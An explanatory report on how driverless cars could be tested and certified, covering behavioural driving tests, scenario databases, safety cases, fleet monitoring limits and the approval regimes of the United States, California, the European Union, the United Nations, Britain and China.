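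The group tried the test on Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the system passed 6 of the 14 skills in the first part. It obeyed every traffic light and never hit a pedestrian at a crossing, but it had a collision in 79 per cent of runs in which someone crossed the road elsewhere. In about 3,500 laps of the second part, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

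The second part also revealed a fault nobody had set out to test for. When another car entered a small roundabout in one particular position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. The group reported this and Autoware's developers fixed it. Such a test can therefore find situations nobody has thought of, if they involve ordinary vehicles in unusual positions. It will not include a police officer waving traffic through a red light unless somebody adds one to the simulator.

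The group tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving on a real track. It faced a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, both mounted on robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases. This shows that the test works on a commercial product, but ten cases are too few to establish the product's reliability.

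The trials left out abilities that matter in unusual situations. The Autoware tests didn't show whether the software could detect other road users, because it was given their true positions. None of the 14 skills involves cones, closed lanes, school buses or police, so a car could pass and still have every fault described in Waymo's recent recalls.

Liu and colleagues justify starting with ordinary driving by citing a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their method also allows for more skills, and the article in The Hill describes a version with roughly 50 tests. It adds that, in the first part, several commercial systems showed weaknesses that their developers then had to correct. Future Transport-News' *Detroit begins automated shuttle testing at Mcity* reports that the university has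 also used the two-part test on a shuttle for elderly and disabled people. Liu acknowledged to Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans*, that no such test could prevent every crash.

### Scenario databases and simulators

A certifier needs more scenarios than any single organisation has recorded. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes European projects that link separate databases so that one search can reach all of them. The projects are also developing measures of how well a set of scenarios covers an operating domain.

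One simple measure of a scenario database is the share of possible combinations of conditions for which it has at least one scenario. Six types of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and 20 events make 1,440 combinations, so a database with scenarios for 1,296 of them covers 90 per cent. The missing tenth might account for hardly any driving or for most of the danger, so a better measure would weight each combination by how often it occurs and how much harm it could do.

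Even full coverage means only that the database includes every combination on a list someone wrote. If the list has no entry for a person directing traffic, the coverage measure can't reveal the omission. A certifier can check the list by taking a new sample of driving and counting the encounters that fit none of the list's categories.

Databases also help a certifier estimate risk. Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply the frequency of each scenario by the chance that it leads to a crash and by the severity of the crash, then add up the results. Suppose a car meets a closed lane every 1,000 miles, enters one in every 100 closed lanes it meets, and injures someone in one of every 500 entries. It would then injure someone once every 50 million miles.

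Traffic data can supply the first of those numbers and hidden tests can supply the second, but the third is much harder to measure. Waymo reported no injuries in its 11 closed-lane entries in autumn 2026, but a sample that small is consistent with an injury in as many as 24 per cent of entries. A certifier would need simulations, or track tests with dummy workers, to narrow the range.

Simulations are useful evidence only if somebody has compared them with reality. Liu's group found that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, versus 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan, with a similar mix of crash types. This is good evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic on average, but it doesn't show that simulated drivers react realistically to a driverless car that stops in an odd place, or that simulated camera images look right in heavy spray.

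A certifier could check the simulator for a particular use by picking simulated tests at random and repeating them on a track. If the car passed 59 of these tests in simulation and passes them all again on the track, the certifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the simulator's passes are wrong. The sample should include staged floods, roadblocks and other unusual scenes, because a simulator that is accurate for ordinary traffic can still be poor for these.

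### A safety case for closed lanes

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence in one argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Warwick and Wayve, describes a form of safety case that also includes "defeaters", which are specific reasons the argument might be wrong. The company has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

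A small safety case for closed lanes might start from the claim that the car does not endanger people at lane closures. It could divide this into five narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises closed lanes | No failures in 300 hidden tests | Crews may use layouts that the tests left out |
| It stays out of lanes it knows are closed | Simulated conflicts with its other driving rules | The next release may create a new conflict |
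| It slows down and asks for help when unsure | Records of requests near roadworks | It won't ask if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one |
| It harms nobody if it gets in | Track tests with dummy workers | A worker may step out from behind a lorry |
| The company learns of every entry | Comparison with road crews' schedules | Emergency closures have no schedule |

The certifier should use these doubts to decide what to ask for next. For example, it could add night-time and emergency closures to the hidden tests and require the company to repeat the simulated conflicts for every release. If the company can't settle a doubt, it can narrow the operating domain until it does.

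Writing the argument down can also expose a mistake in the arithmetic. Suppose the car fails to recognise one closed lane in 100, and asks for help in nine out of ten scenes that are difficult to interpret. Multiplying the two failure rates suggests that it will enter one closed lane in 1,000 without asking for help. But the closures it misses are the ones the software classifies as open road, so it may not ask for help in any of them, and the true figure could be one in 100.

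Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, want companies to build the safety case while they design the car. A company that collects evidence first tends to build its argument around whatever it has, a bias the paper links to severe accidents in fields such as aviation. Their example is an automated lorry that isn't designed for heavy snow. To show that the lorry is safe when snow begins, the company has to show that the lorry measures the snowfall correctly, recognises that it has left its operating domain, and carries out its fallback.

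### Standards and assessors

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should address. It lists topics and common pitfalls, and the company has to explain how it has dealt with them. It does not include a driving test or set a maximum crash rate. An independent assessor checks whether the safety case is complete and whether the evidence supports its claims. The assessor can be an employee of the company who is sufficiently independent of the developers, so the standard does not require third-party certification.

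ISO/TS 5083, an international specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing level 3 and 4 automated driving systems. Chen and colleagues explain that it builds on two earlier standards, one for faults, such as a broken sensor, and one for dangers that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera that can't see through glare. An assessor can use the specification to look for gaps in a company's work, but following it does not prove that the car drives safely. Liu and colleagues object that standards of this kind focus on the vehicle's own systems and neglect how it behaves in traffic.

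Safety cases are harder to write for a single network that turns images into a path, because its recognition and planning can't be examined separately. Chen and colleagues divide the argument by stage of development instead, from setting requirements to monitoring cars in use. At each stage, they look for gaps under six headings, including people, methods and measurement. They warn that a company can't rely on standards alone, since few have been validated for such a system.

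*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) begins to do the same for vision-language-action models, which can take instructions in words. It presents a safety case for SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator using a camera. The safety case has to show that the model rejects dangerous instructions, such as one to reverse into traffic, and carries out safe ones. It covers nine manoeuvres and situations, including overtaking and changing lanes.

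This addresses a real danger, but a different one from a strange scene on the road. A certifier should be wary if a company offers its model's written reasoning as evidence that the model understands such scenes, because the explanations of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 did not always match its path.

TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo and Mobileye examined procedures, so they did not measure how often the cars fail at closed lanes or around school buses. A good procedure for writing safety cases makes a sound safety case more likely, but somebody still has to examine the one for the software on the road. A certifier should publish which software version it examined, in what operating domain, and which doubts it left unresolved, so that a city or an insurer can tell how much a favourable result covers.

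### Monitoring cars in use

Once the cars carry passengers, the certifier can check whether the claims in the safety case remain true. Loba and colleagues attach an indicator to each claim. For the lorry in snow, the indicators include how often it fails to detect heavy snowfall and how often its fallback succeeds. If an indicator crosses its limit, the company investigates and may have to narrow the operating domain or change the sensors.

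One useful indicator is how often the fleet meets a new kind of unusual situation, which the Good-Turing estimate can measure. A sudden rise might mean that the company has entered a city unlike the others it operates in. Near misses are also useful because they happen much more often than crashes. But a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane may not brake hard or come close to anyone, so the certifier also needs reports from police, road crews and bus operators.

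Requests for remote assistance are harder to interpret, because a fall in requests could mean that the software has either improved or become overconfident. A certifier could tell the difference by having people review a random sample of scenes and count how often the car should have requested assistance but didn't.

A certifier would need records that show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can stop a car from following its planned path. In an invented example, the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only four mistakes, an assessor would not know how many were dangerous. The paper shows that even a cautious attempt to allow for the missing detail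 can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions.

Limits also have to allow for chance. Suppose a certifier accepts an average of five serious near misses a month and restricts the fleet if there are ten or more in one month. A fleet that averages five would reach ten by chance in about 3 per cent of months, while one that averages 15 would do so in 93 per cent. A lower limit would catch dangerous fleets more often but also restrict safe ones more often.

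The certifier should set the limits before launch, and the company should need the certifier's permission to relax them. If Waymo had agreed to stop driving on freeways after its cars entered closed lanes twice in a month, it would have stopped before the last three entries of autumn 2026. After the first illegal passes of school buses in 2025, a similar limit could have kept the cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day while engineers looked for the cause.

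### Putting the evidence together

Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method under development at the United Nations that combines simulation, track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring. A certifier could arrange these in stages:

1. The company defines its operating domain and submits a safety case, including its unanswered doubts and its record of past failures.
2. The certifier runs hidden tests in simulation and repeats a random sample on a track. It draws some of the scenarios from people who have never worked on the car.
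3. A small fleet carries passengers in part of the domain, with limits on each indicator.
4. The fleet grows in steps. Each step depends on the evidence from the one before, and crossing a limit shrinks the domain at once.
5. For each update, the company repeats the tests that the change could affect and installs the new software in a few cars first. The certifier checks a sample of updates and adds every new kind of failure to its pool of tests.

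Salako and Muhammad describe research by Bishop and colleagues on how fast such a fleet could grow. In this approach, called confidence bootstrapping, the company takes only a small risk at first, and safe driving then justifies a larger fleet.

Suppose the tests leave a 10 per cent chance that the software has a fault that injures someone once every million miles. Over the first 3 million miles, the expected number of injuries from this fault is 0.3. If the fleet completes that distance without such an injury, the chance that the fault exists falls to about 0.55 per cent. The fleet could then drive about 55 million more miles before the expected number of injuries reached 0.3 again.

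Early mileage gives little evidence about rarer faults. If a fault injures someone only once every 100 million miles, driving the first 3 million miles without such an injury reduces the chance that the fault exists only from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent. The certifier therefore has to keep monitoring the fleet for as long as it drives.

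## What the law requires in the United States, Europe, Britain and China

American federal law lets a company carry passengers in a driverless car without any outside check on how it drives. California also requires permits, the European Union requires a public authority to approve the vehicle first, and Britain and China are introducing new national rules. The rules also differ in what evidence a company must provide, what a car must do in an unusual situation, and who can take it off the road.

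### Equipment rules in the United States

Under self-certification, vehicle makers in the United States declare that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA investigates if a vehicle appears not to comply. The standards mostly cover equipment, such as brakes, mirrors, wipers and airbags. The brake standard, for example, limits a car's stopping distance but doesn't cover when the car should stop, because that was always the driver's decision. The states decide who is fit to drive by testing and licensing people. An automated driving system is equipment that does a person's job, so neither the federal standards nor state licensing fits it well.

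Waymo's cars still have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet the equipment standards regardless of how well the software drives. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) acknowledged that the agency's notices had focused more on vehicle design than on the driving system's performance.

Federal regulators begin supervising how self-driving cars drive after the cars are deployed. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or certain driver assistance systems. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June 2025, when it simplified the rules, and the end of that year. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls, some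 of which may concern driver assistance.

Companies have to report only crashes, so a car that drives through a line of cones without hitting anything may not appear in their reports. NHTSA opened its 2025 investigation into Waymo and school buses because of a media report.

If NHTSA finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, it can order a recall, although companies usually recall their vehicles before it does. But the agency never gave Waymo a permit to drive, so it has no permit to suspend while it investigates.

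### How Zoox got an exemption

Zoox and Tesla have both built taxis without a steering wheel or pedals, which makes the equipment standards a serious obstacle. Gear Live (2026) reports that Zoox first tried to certify its vehicle itself, in July 2022, and that NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023 into the process and data behind the certification.

In August 2025 NHTSA exempted Zoox's vehicles from the standards for demonstrations. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that Zoox would have to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with the standards. NHTSA's letter limited the exemption to listed vehicles and barred Zoox from using them for paid rides.

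To charge fares, Zoox needed a commercial exemption, which involves a more public process. NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and give reasons for its decision. In March, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the application and on what conditions to attach. It granted the exemption in July.

NHTSA exempted Zoox's vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, rear visibility and brakes. It did so on the legal ground that full compliance would have kept Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026) and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

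The safety finding mainly concerned equipment. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) that the vehicle's systems exceeded what a compliant vehicle would need. He added that the agency still wanted to ensure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately".

NHTSA's conditions for Zoox's exemption do cover the driving. Zoox has to report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and keep its remote operators in the United States. The agency also issues an "operational authorization" setting the terms on which the vehicles may run. It can expand or tighten those terms as the technology changes, and can end the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

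This is similar to the staged growth that a certifier could require, but much depends on how strictly NHTSA uses its powers. In the month that NHTSA granted the exemption, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because the software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at an active emergency. The exemption allows the company to deploy more than 20 times that number in the first year.

### How Tesla certified the Cybercab

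Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the car as meeting all applicable standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining the data and process behind the certification, including how far it relied on Tesla's decision that certain standards did not apply to the car.

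Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that Tesla followed the normal procedure by self-certifying. The dispute is over whether a company can self-certify a car that lacks controls mentioned in the standards.

Tesla has a plausible argument for omitting some of the missing parts. Morrison told Bloomberg in July that the federal standards don't require a steering wheel, although they refer to one indirectly. Tesla's case is weaker for the brake pedal. NHTSA proposed in June to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that people can never drive, which suggests that it thinks the requirement still applies to them. The agency has said that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes changing them. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla and the Trump administration both want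 to remove such barriers but may disagree about how quickly.

The investigation could establish whether the Cybercab needs a brake pedal, but it isn't designed to assess whether the car can handle a police roadblock. If NHTSA accepts the certification, Tesla can operate without the federal conditions that Zoox agreed to. If NHTSA rejects it, Tesla could apply for an exemption. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a rule in July that allows exemptions for vehicles a company has already built.

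At present, a taxi with an exemption gets closer federal supervision of its driving than a Waymo with a steering wheel. This may not last, because the same announcement says that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once NHTSA has updated the equipment standards. Unless a standard for driving is ready by then, the agency will lose its main way to attach conditions to a new driverless taxi before it enters service.

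### Plans for a federal driving standard

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the agency proposed AV STEP. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) describes it as a voluntary framework for evaluating and overseeing vehicles with automated driving systems. Companies that applied would have needed an independent assessment of their safety processes, including the safety case. This was the closest the federal government had come to third-party certification, but any company whose cars met the equipment standards could have avoided the assessment by not applying.

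NHTSA later withdrew the proposal, according to *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. The agency is now working on a mandatory standard for driving. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies" that an automated driving system must have, write objective and repeatable tests for them, and choose measures that predict and track safety for each competency.

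Morrison said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that officials want to finish the standard before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Sidley doubts they will, because officials are still asking the public how to measure performance. In July NHTSA also announced a $5 million partnership with an industry consortium to gather data for the standard. That project will last three years, so it may finish after the deadline.

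US law requires federal vehicle standards to be practicable and objective. Morrison wants a maker to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. That requirement works well for braking distances but conflicts with hidden tests, because a company that doesn't know the scenarios can't be certain of passing. NHTSA might get around this by publishing the kinds of scenario, the selection method and the pass mark while keeping the individual scenarios secret. A company that failed could still argue in court that the test was not objective.

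For now, the federal government deals with unusual situations mostly through recalls and advice. NHTSA is updating its guidance for developers for the first time since 2017, especially on emergency crews, remote assistance and what a car does after a crash. Several of the worst failures so far, including Cruise's 2023 crash, involved these issues. But companies can ignore the guidance without breaking the law.

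### California's permits

California decides which companies may operate driverless cars in the state. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides* (Walford, 2026) reported in July that Zoox planned to start charging in Las Vegas in August, but still needed driverless deployment permits from both California agencies before it could charge in San Francisco.

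When Waymo got its deployment permit, the rules required a maker to describe its operating domain and certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied they were safe. The rules did not include a driving test run by the state. A public authority therefore makes the final decision on a permit but leaves most of the examination to the maker.

The main advantage of California's system is that the state can act quickly when something goes wrong. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than 11 weeks later, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. The department can also restrict a permit without suspending it, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways but let Waymo keep operating on city streets.

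Other states have different rules. Texas, where Tesla launched the Cybercab, passed a law in 2025 that requires commercial driverless cars to have state authorisation, which the state can suspend if the cars endanger the public. A company that loses its permission in one state may therefore keep running the same software in another.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace this mixture with a national system. The SELF DRIVE Act would require makers to write a safety case for each automated driving system. According to Smart Cities Dive, an early draft required them to submit it to NHTSA but let them certify it themselves. Investigators could compare the safety case with the car's later behaviour. But this would not be third-party certification, because nobody outside the company would have to agree with the safety case before the car carried passengers.

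The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles and let companies build cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). An industry group that represents Waymo and others supports it, while unions oppose it. If the final wording covered permits like California's, states would lose the power used to stop Cruise and take Waymo off the freeways. NHTSA would then need a similar power to suspend a service quickly, or the country would have less control over dangerous cars than it has now.

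A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11. This is the latest action listed on the legislation tracker wtfvote.us (*SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026).

Driverless lorries have had more support. On May 22, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. It would create the first federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles that travel between states, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) says the bill might override at least some state and local rules.

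The bill would also settle a dispute about warning devices. The driver of a broken-down lorry normally has to get out and place warning triangles on the road, which a driverless lorry cannot do. This is one of many legal rules written on the assumption that a person will be there when something goes wrong.

After the committee vote, the bill still needed approval from the full House, according to the Office of Congressman Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

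### Type approval in the European Union

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, a national authority must approve the design of a fully automated vehicle before the maker can sell it or put it into service. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or along a fixed route, as well as cars that park themselves. It limits small-series approval for passenger cars to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, although the European Commission has said it wants to relax the limits.

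The maker supplies documents on the system's design, its safety analysis and how the company manages safety. The authority, or a testing organisation it has designated (a "technical service"), then audits these documents and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The maker can also use simulations as evidence if it shows that they are realistic. After approval, the maker has to report serious incidents and monitor how the vehicles perform.

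To deal with unusual situations, the regulation sets separate requirements for ordinary traffic, critical situations such as an imminent collision, the edge of the operating domain, and failures of the system itself. If the vehicle cannot continue, it must carry out a fallback that brings it to a safe stop. A flooded road would probably count as the edge of the domain for a taxi approved only for dry streets. A rolling police roadblock is harder to classify, because the road and the weather can both be within the domain.

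The regulation also suggests an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This is considerably stricter than Steven Shladover's figure for American drivers, which is one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours. No company could show that it meets the limit by driving before launch, because it would need about 30 million hours without a death to be 95 per cent confident. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to do that. The authority therefore has to rely on the maker's analysis and simulations.

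A technical service must be independent of the companies whose vehicles it tests, and the authority has to check its competence. But a maker can usually choose which technical service to hire, and pays it. The maker can also choose which member state's authority to ask for approval, because every other member state has to recognise the result. These arrangements give the testers and the authorities a reason to keep makers happy. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar incentive when the factories they audited chose and paid them.

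The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 showed how type approval can fail. The company had programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. European authorities had approved the cars, and American researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Driving software could also become too specialised for a known test, even if nobody intended to cheat.

The Commission proposed in 2016 to cut the financial links between makers and technical services, but under the law the EU adopted in 2018, makers can still pay technical services directly. The law did increase supervision of technical services, and it let the Commission test vehicles itself, order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

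The authority that approved a vehicle can withdraw its approval, and other countries can restrict the vehicle if it poses a serious risk. Vehicle approval doesn't entitle a company to run a taxi service. Member states keep the right to decide where and how driverless vehicles operate, so a company may also need a city's permission.

Germany approved a driverless parking service at Stuttgart airport in 2022 under its national law. Drivers leave certain Mercedes cars at the garage entrance, and the cars park themselves. The low speed and fixed location make this much easier to approve than a taxi service across a city.

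### The United Nations rules

On June 24, 2026, countries at the United Nations also adopted two versions of a common regulation on automated driving systems, which NHTSA calls the world's first unified framework for fully driverless vehicles. The United States, China, Japan and European countries voted in favour.

The UN rules have two versions because the countries belong to different treaties. One version falls under a 1958 agreement, in which countries that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's type approvals under it. The EU, Britain and Japan belong to this agreement, but the United States and China do not. A UN regulation adopted in June normally takes effect the following January. The other version falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China and doesn't require type approval. A country that votes for a regulation under this agreement has to consider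 it through its own rule-making process, but the vote does not change national law.

According to NHTSA's summary of the draft, makers would need a safety management system, a valid safety case, a suitable testing environment and a way to monitor vehicles after deployment. The assessment combines tests with audits and monitoring. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that the maker gives its safety case to the approval authority, which decides whether the system meets the legal requirements. The authority can examine the maker's test reports and repeat some tests as spot checks.

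An earlier UN regulation, on systems that keep a car in its lane, shows why it is difficult to judge a safety case. Some of its requirements are specific, such as a minimum distance from the vehicle in front, and a test can show whether the car meets them. Others are more general, such as the rule that the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and somebody has to decide which collisions those are.

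This decision matters a great deal for unusual situations. Suppose a situation occurs once per 100 million miles, and each taxi in a fleet of 1,000 drives 50,000 miles a year. A single taxi would encounter the situation about once in 2,000 years, but the fleet would encounter it about once every two years. A maker could dismiss the situation as unforeseeable by considering one car at a time, but an authority that considers the whole fleet should expect the maker to prepare for it.

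The EU compares an automated vehicle with a "competent and carefully driven manual vehicle", a standard that also needs a more exact definition. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and judge how well they drive, and researchers then look for measurable limits that separate competent driving from the rest. Op den Camp and de Gelder have so far tested the method only for keeping a distance on motorways, which is far simpler than responding to a police officer.

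American regulators will have trouble using the UN text as it stands, because assessing a safety case requires judgement, whereas a federal standard has to set an objective test for every maker. NHTSA describes its own planned standard as the first that can meet American law's strict requirement for objectivity, which implies that the UN regulation cannot. The United States could therefore support the UN approach abroad while requiring something different at home.

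### Authorisation in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates approval of the driving system from permission to run a service. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The government must also publish a statement of safety principles, which authorised vehicles will have to meet. These principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall.

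This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, so comparisons with all drivers' crash rates, like Waymo's, would support a company's case but not prove it. The safety principles will have to specify what a careful person would do in an unusual situation, and whether a very good record in ordinary traffic can make up for occasional mistakes at roadworks.

Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. A vehicle that travels without anyone able to take over also needs a licensed operator, whose duties include responding to problems during a journey. The transport secretary can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and can fine the companies. Giving false safety information or withholding relevant safety information can be a crime. Such a rule is meant to deter conduct like Cruise's incomplete account of its 2023 crash.

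The act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent others, without deciding who is to blame. Like air accident investigators, they will have powers to enter premises and obtain evidence. This should make it easier to learn whether a collision came from an error in perception, an error in prediction or a remote assistant's mistake, because the public account will not depend on the company alone. Since the inspectors act only after an incident, their work can supplement an examination before launch but can't replace it.

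A taxi service can obtain a separate passenger permit. Before granting one, the government must get the consent of local taxi licensing authorities (in London, Transport for London) and consult the emergency services. The consultation gives firefighters and police officers a chance to describe situations that a developer may have missed, such as how they close a road before any signs arrive.

In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and planned to bring the full act into force in the second half of 2027. Under this timetable, companies can apply for permits to carry passengers before the full authorisation system is in place. Waymo and Wayve have both announced plans for driverless taxis in London.

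### China's national standard

In August 2026 China announced its first mandatory national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that it will take effect on July 1, 2027. The standard will require an automated driving system to be as safe as a "qualified and attentive human driver" doing the same driving, and to avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users.

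The benchmark resembles those in Europe and Britain and will be just as hard to measure. Regulators will probably need simulations to make the comparison, and China introduced standards for simulation testing earlier in 2026.

For level 3 cars, the standard requires the maker to monitor whether the person in the driver's seat can take over. If that person doesn't respond to a request, the car must carry out a fallback on its own. This covers a distracted or sleeping driver, but only if the car detects that it needs help.

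Chinese authorities already require permission before deployment. In December 2025 the industry ministry conditionally approved the first two level 3 models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. Changan's system may drive at up to 50 kilometres per hour in congested traffic on certain roads in Chongqing, and Arcfox's at up to 80 kilometres per hour on certain roads in Beijing. These limits reduce the number of unusual situations the systems can encounter.

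Driverless taxis in China have so far depended largely on local permits. Cities decide where companies may test, when they may remove the safety driver and whether they may charge fares, so Apollo Go can offer a driverless service in one city and only test cars in another. A city can also restrict a service after a failure. In Wuhan, for example, driverless taxis returned to road tests in one district before resuming commercial rides. A national standard should make the minimum requirements more consistent, but local authorities will still influence where the cars run.

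### The systems compared

| | US federal government | California | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges safety | The maker; NHTSA for exemptions | The maker, then two state agencies | A national authority, often with a technical service | The transport secretary | The industry ministry for vehicles; cities for taxi services |
| Main evidence | Compliance with equipment standards; crash reports | The company's application and test record | Documents, audits, simulations, track and road tests | Evidence that the car meets the safety principles | Compliance with the national standard from July 2027 |
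| When the driving is judged | Mostly after deployment | Before and after | Before and after | Before and after, once the full act is in force | Before and after |
| Unusual situations | Guidance and recalls; driving standard planned | Permit conditions; requests to clear emergency areas | Rules for critical situations, the edge of the domain and fallbacks | Comparison with a careful and competent driver | Comparison with a qualified and attentive driver; fallbacks |
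| Who can stop the cars | NHTSA, through a recall or by ending an exemption | The DMV or the Public Utilities Commission | The approval authority; other countries in case of serious risk | The transport secretary | National and city authorities |
| Notable decisions | Exempted Zoox in 2026; investigating the Cybercab | Suspended Cruise in 2023; barred Waymo from freeways in 2026 | Germany approved driverless parking in 2022 | Opened the way for pilots from spring 2026 | Approved two level 3 models in 2025 |
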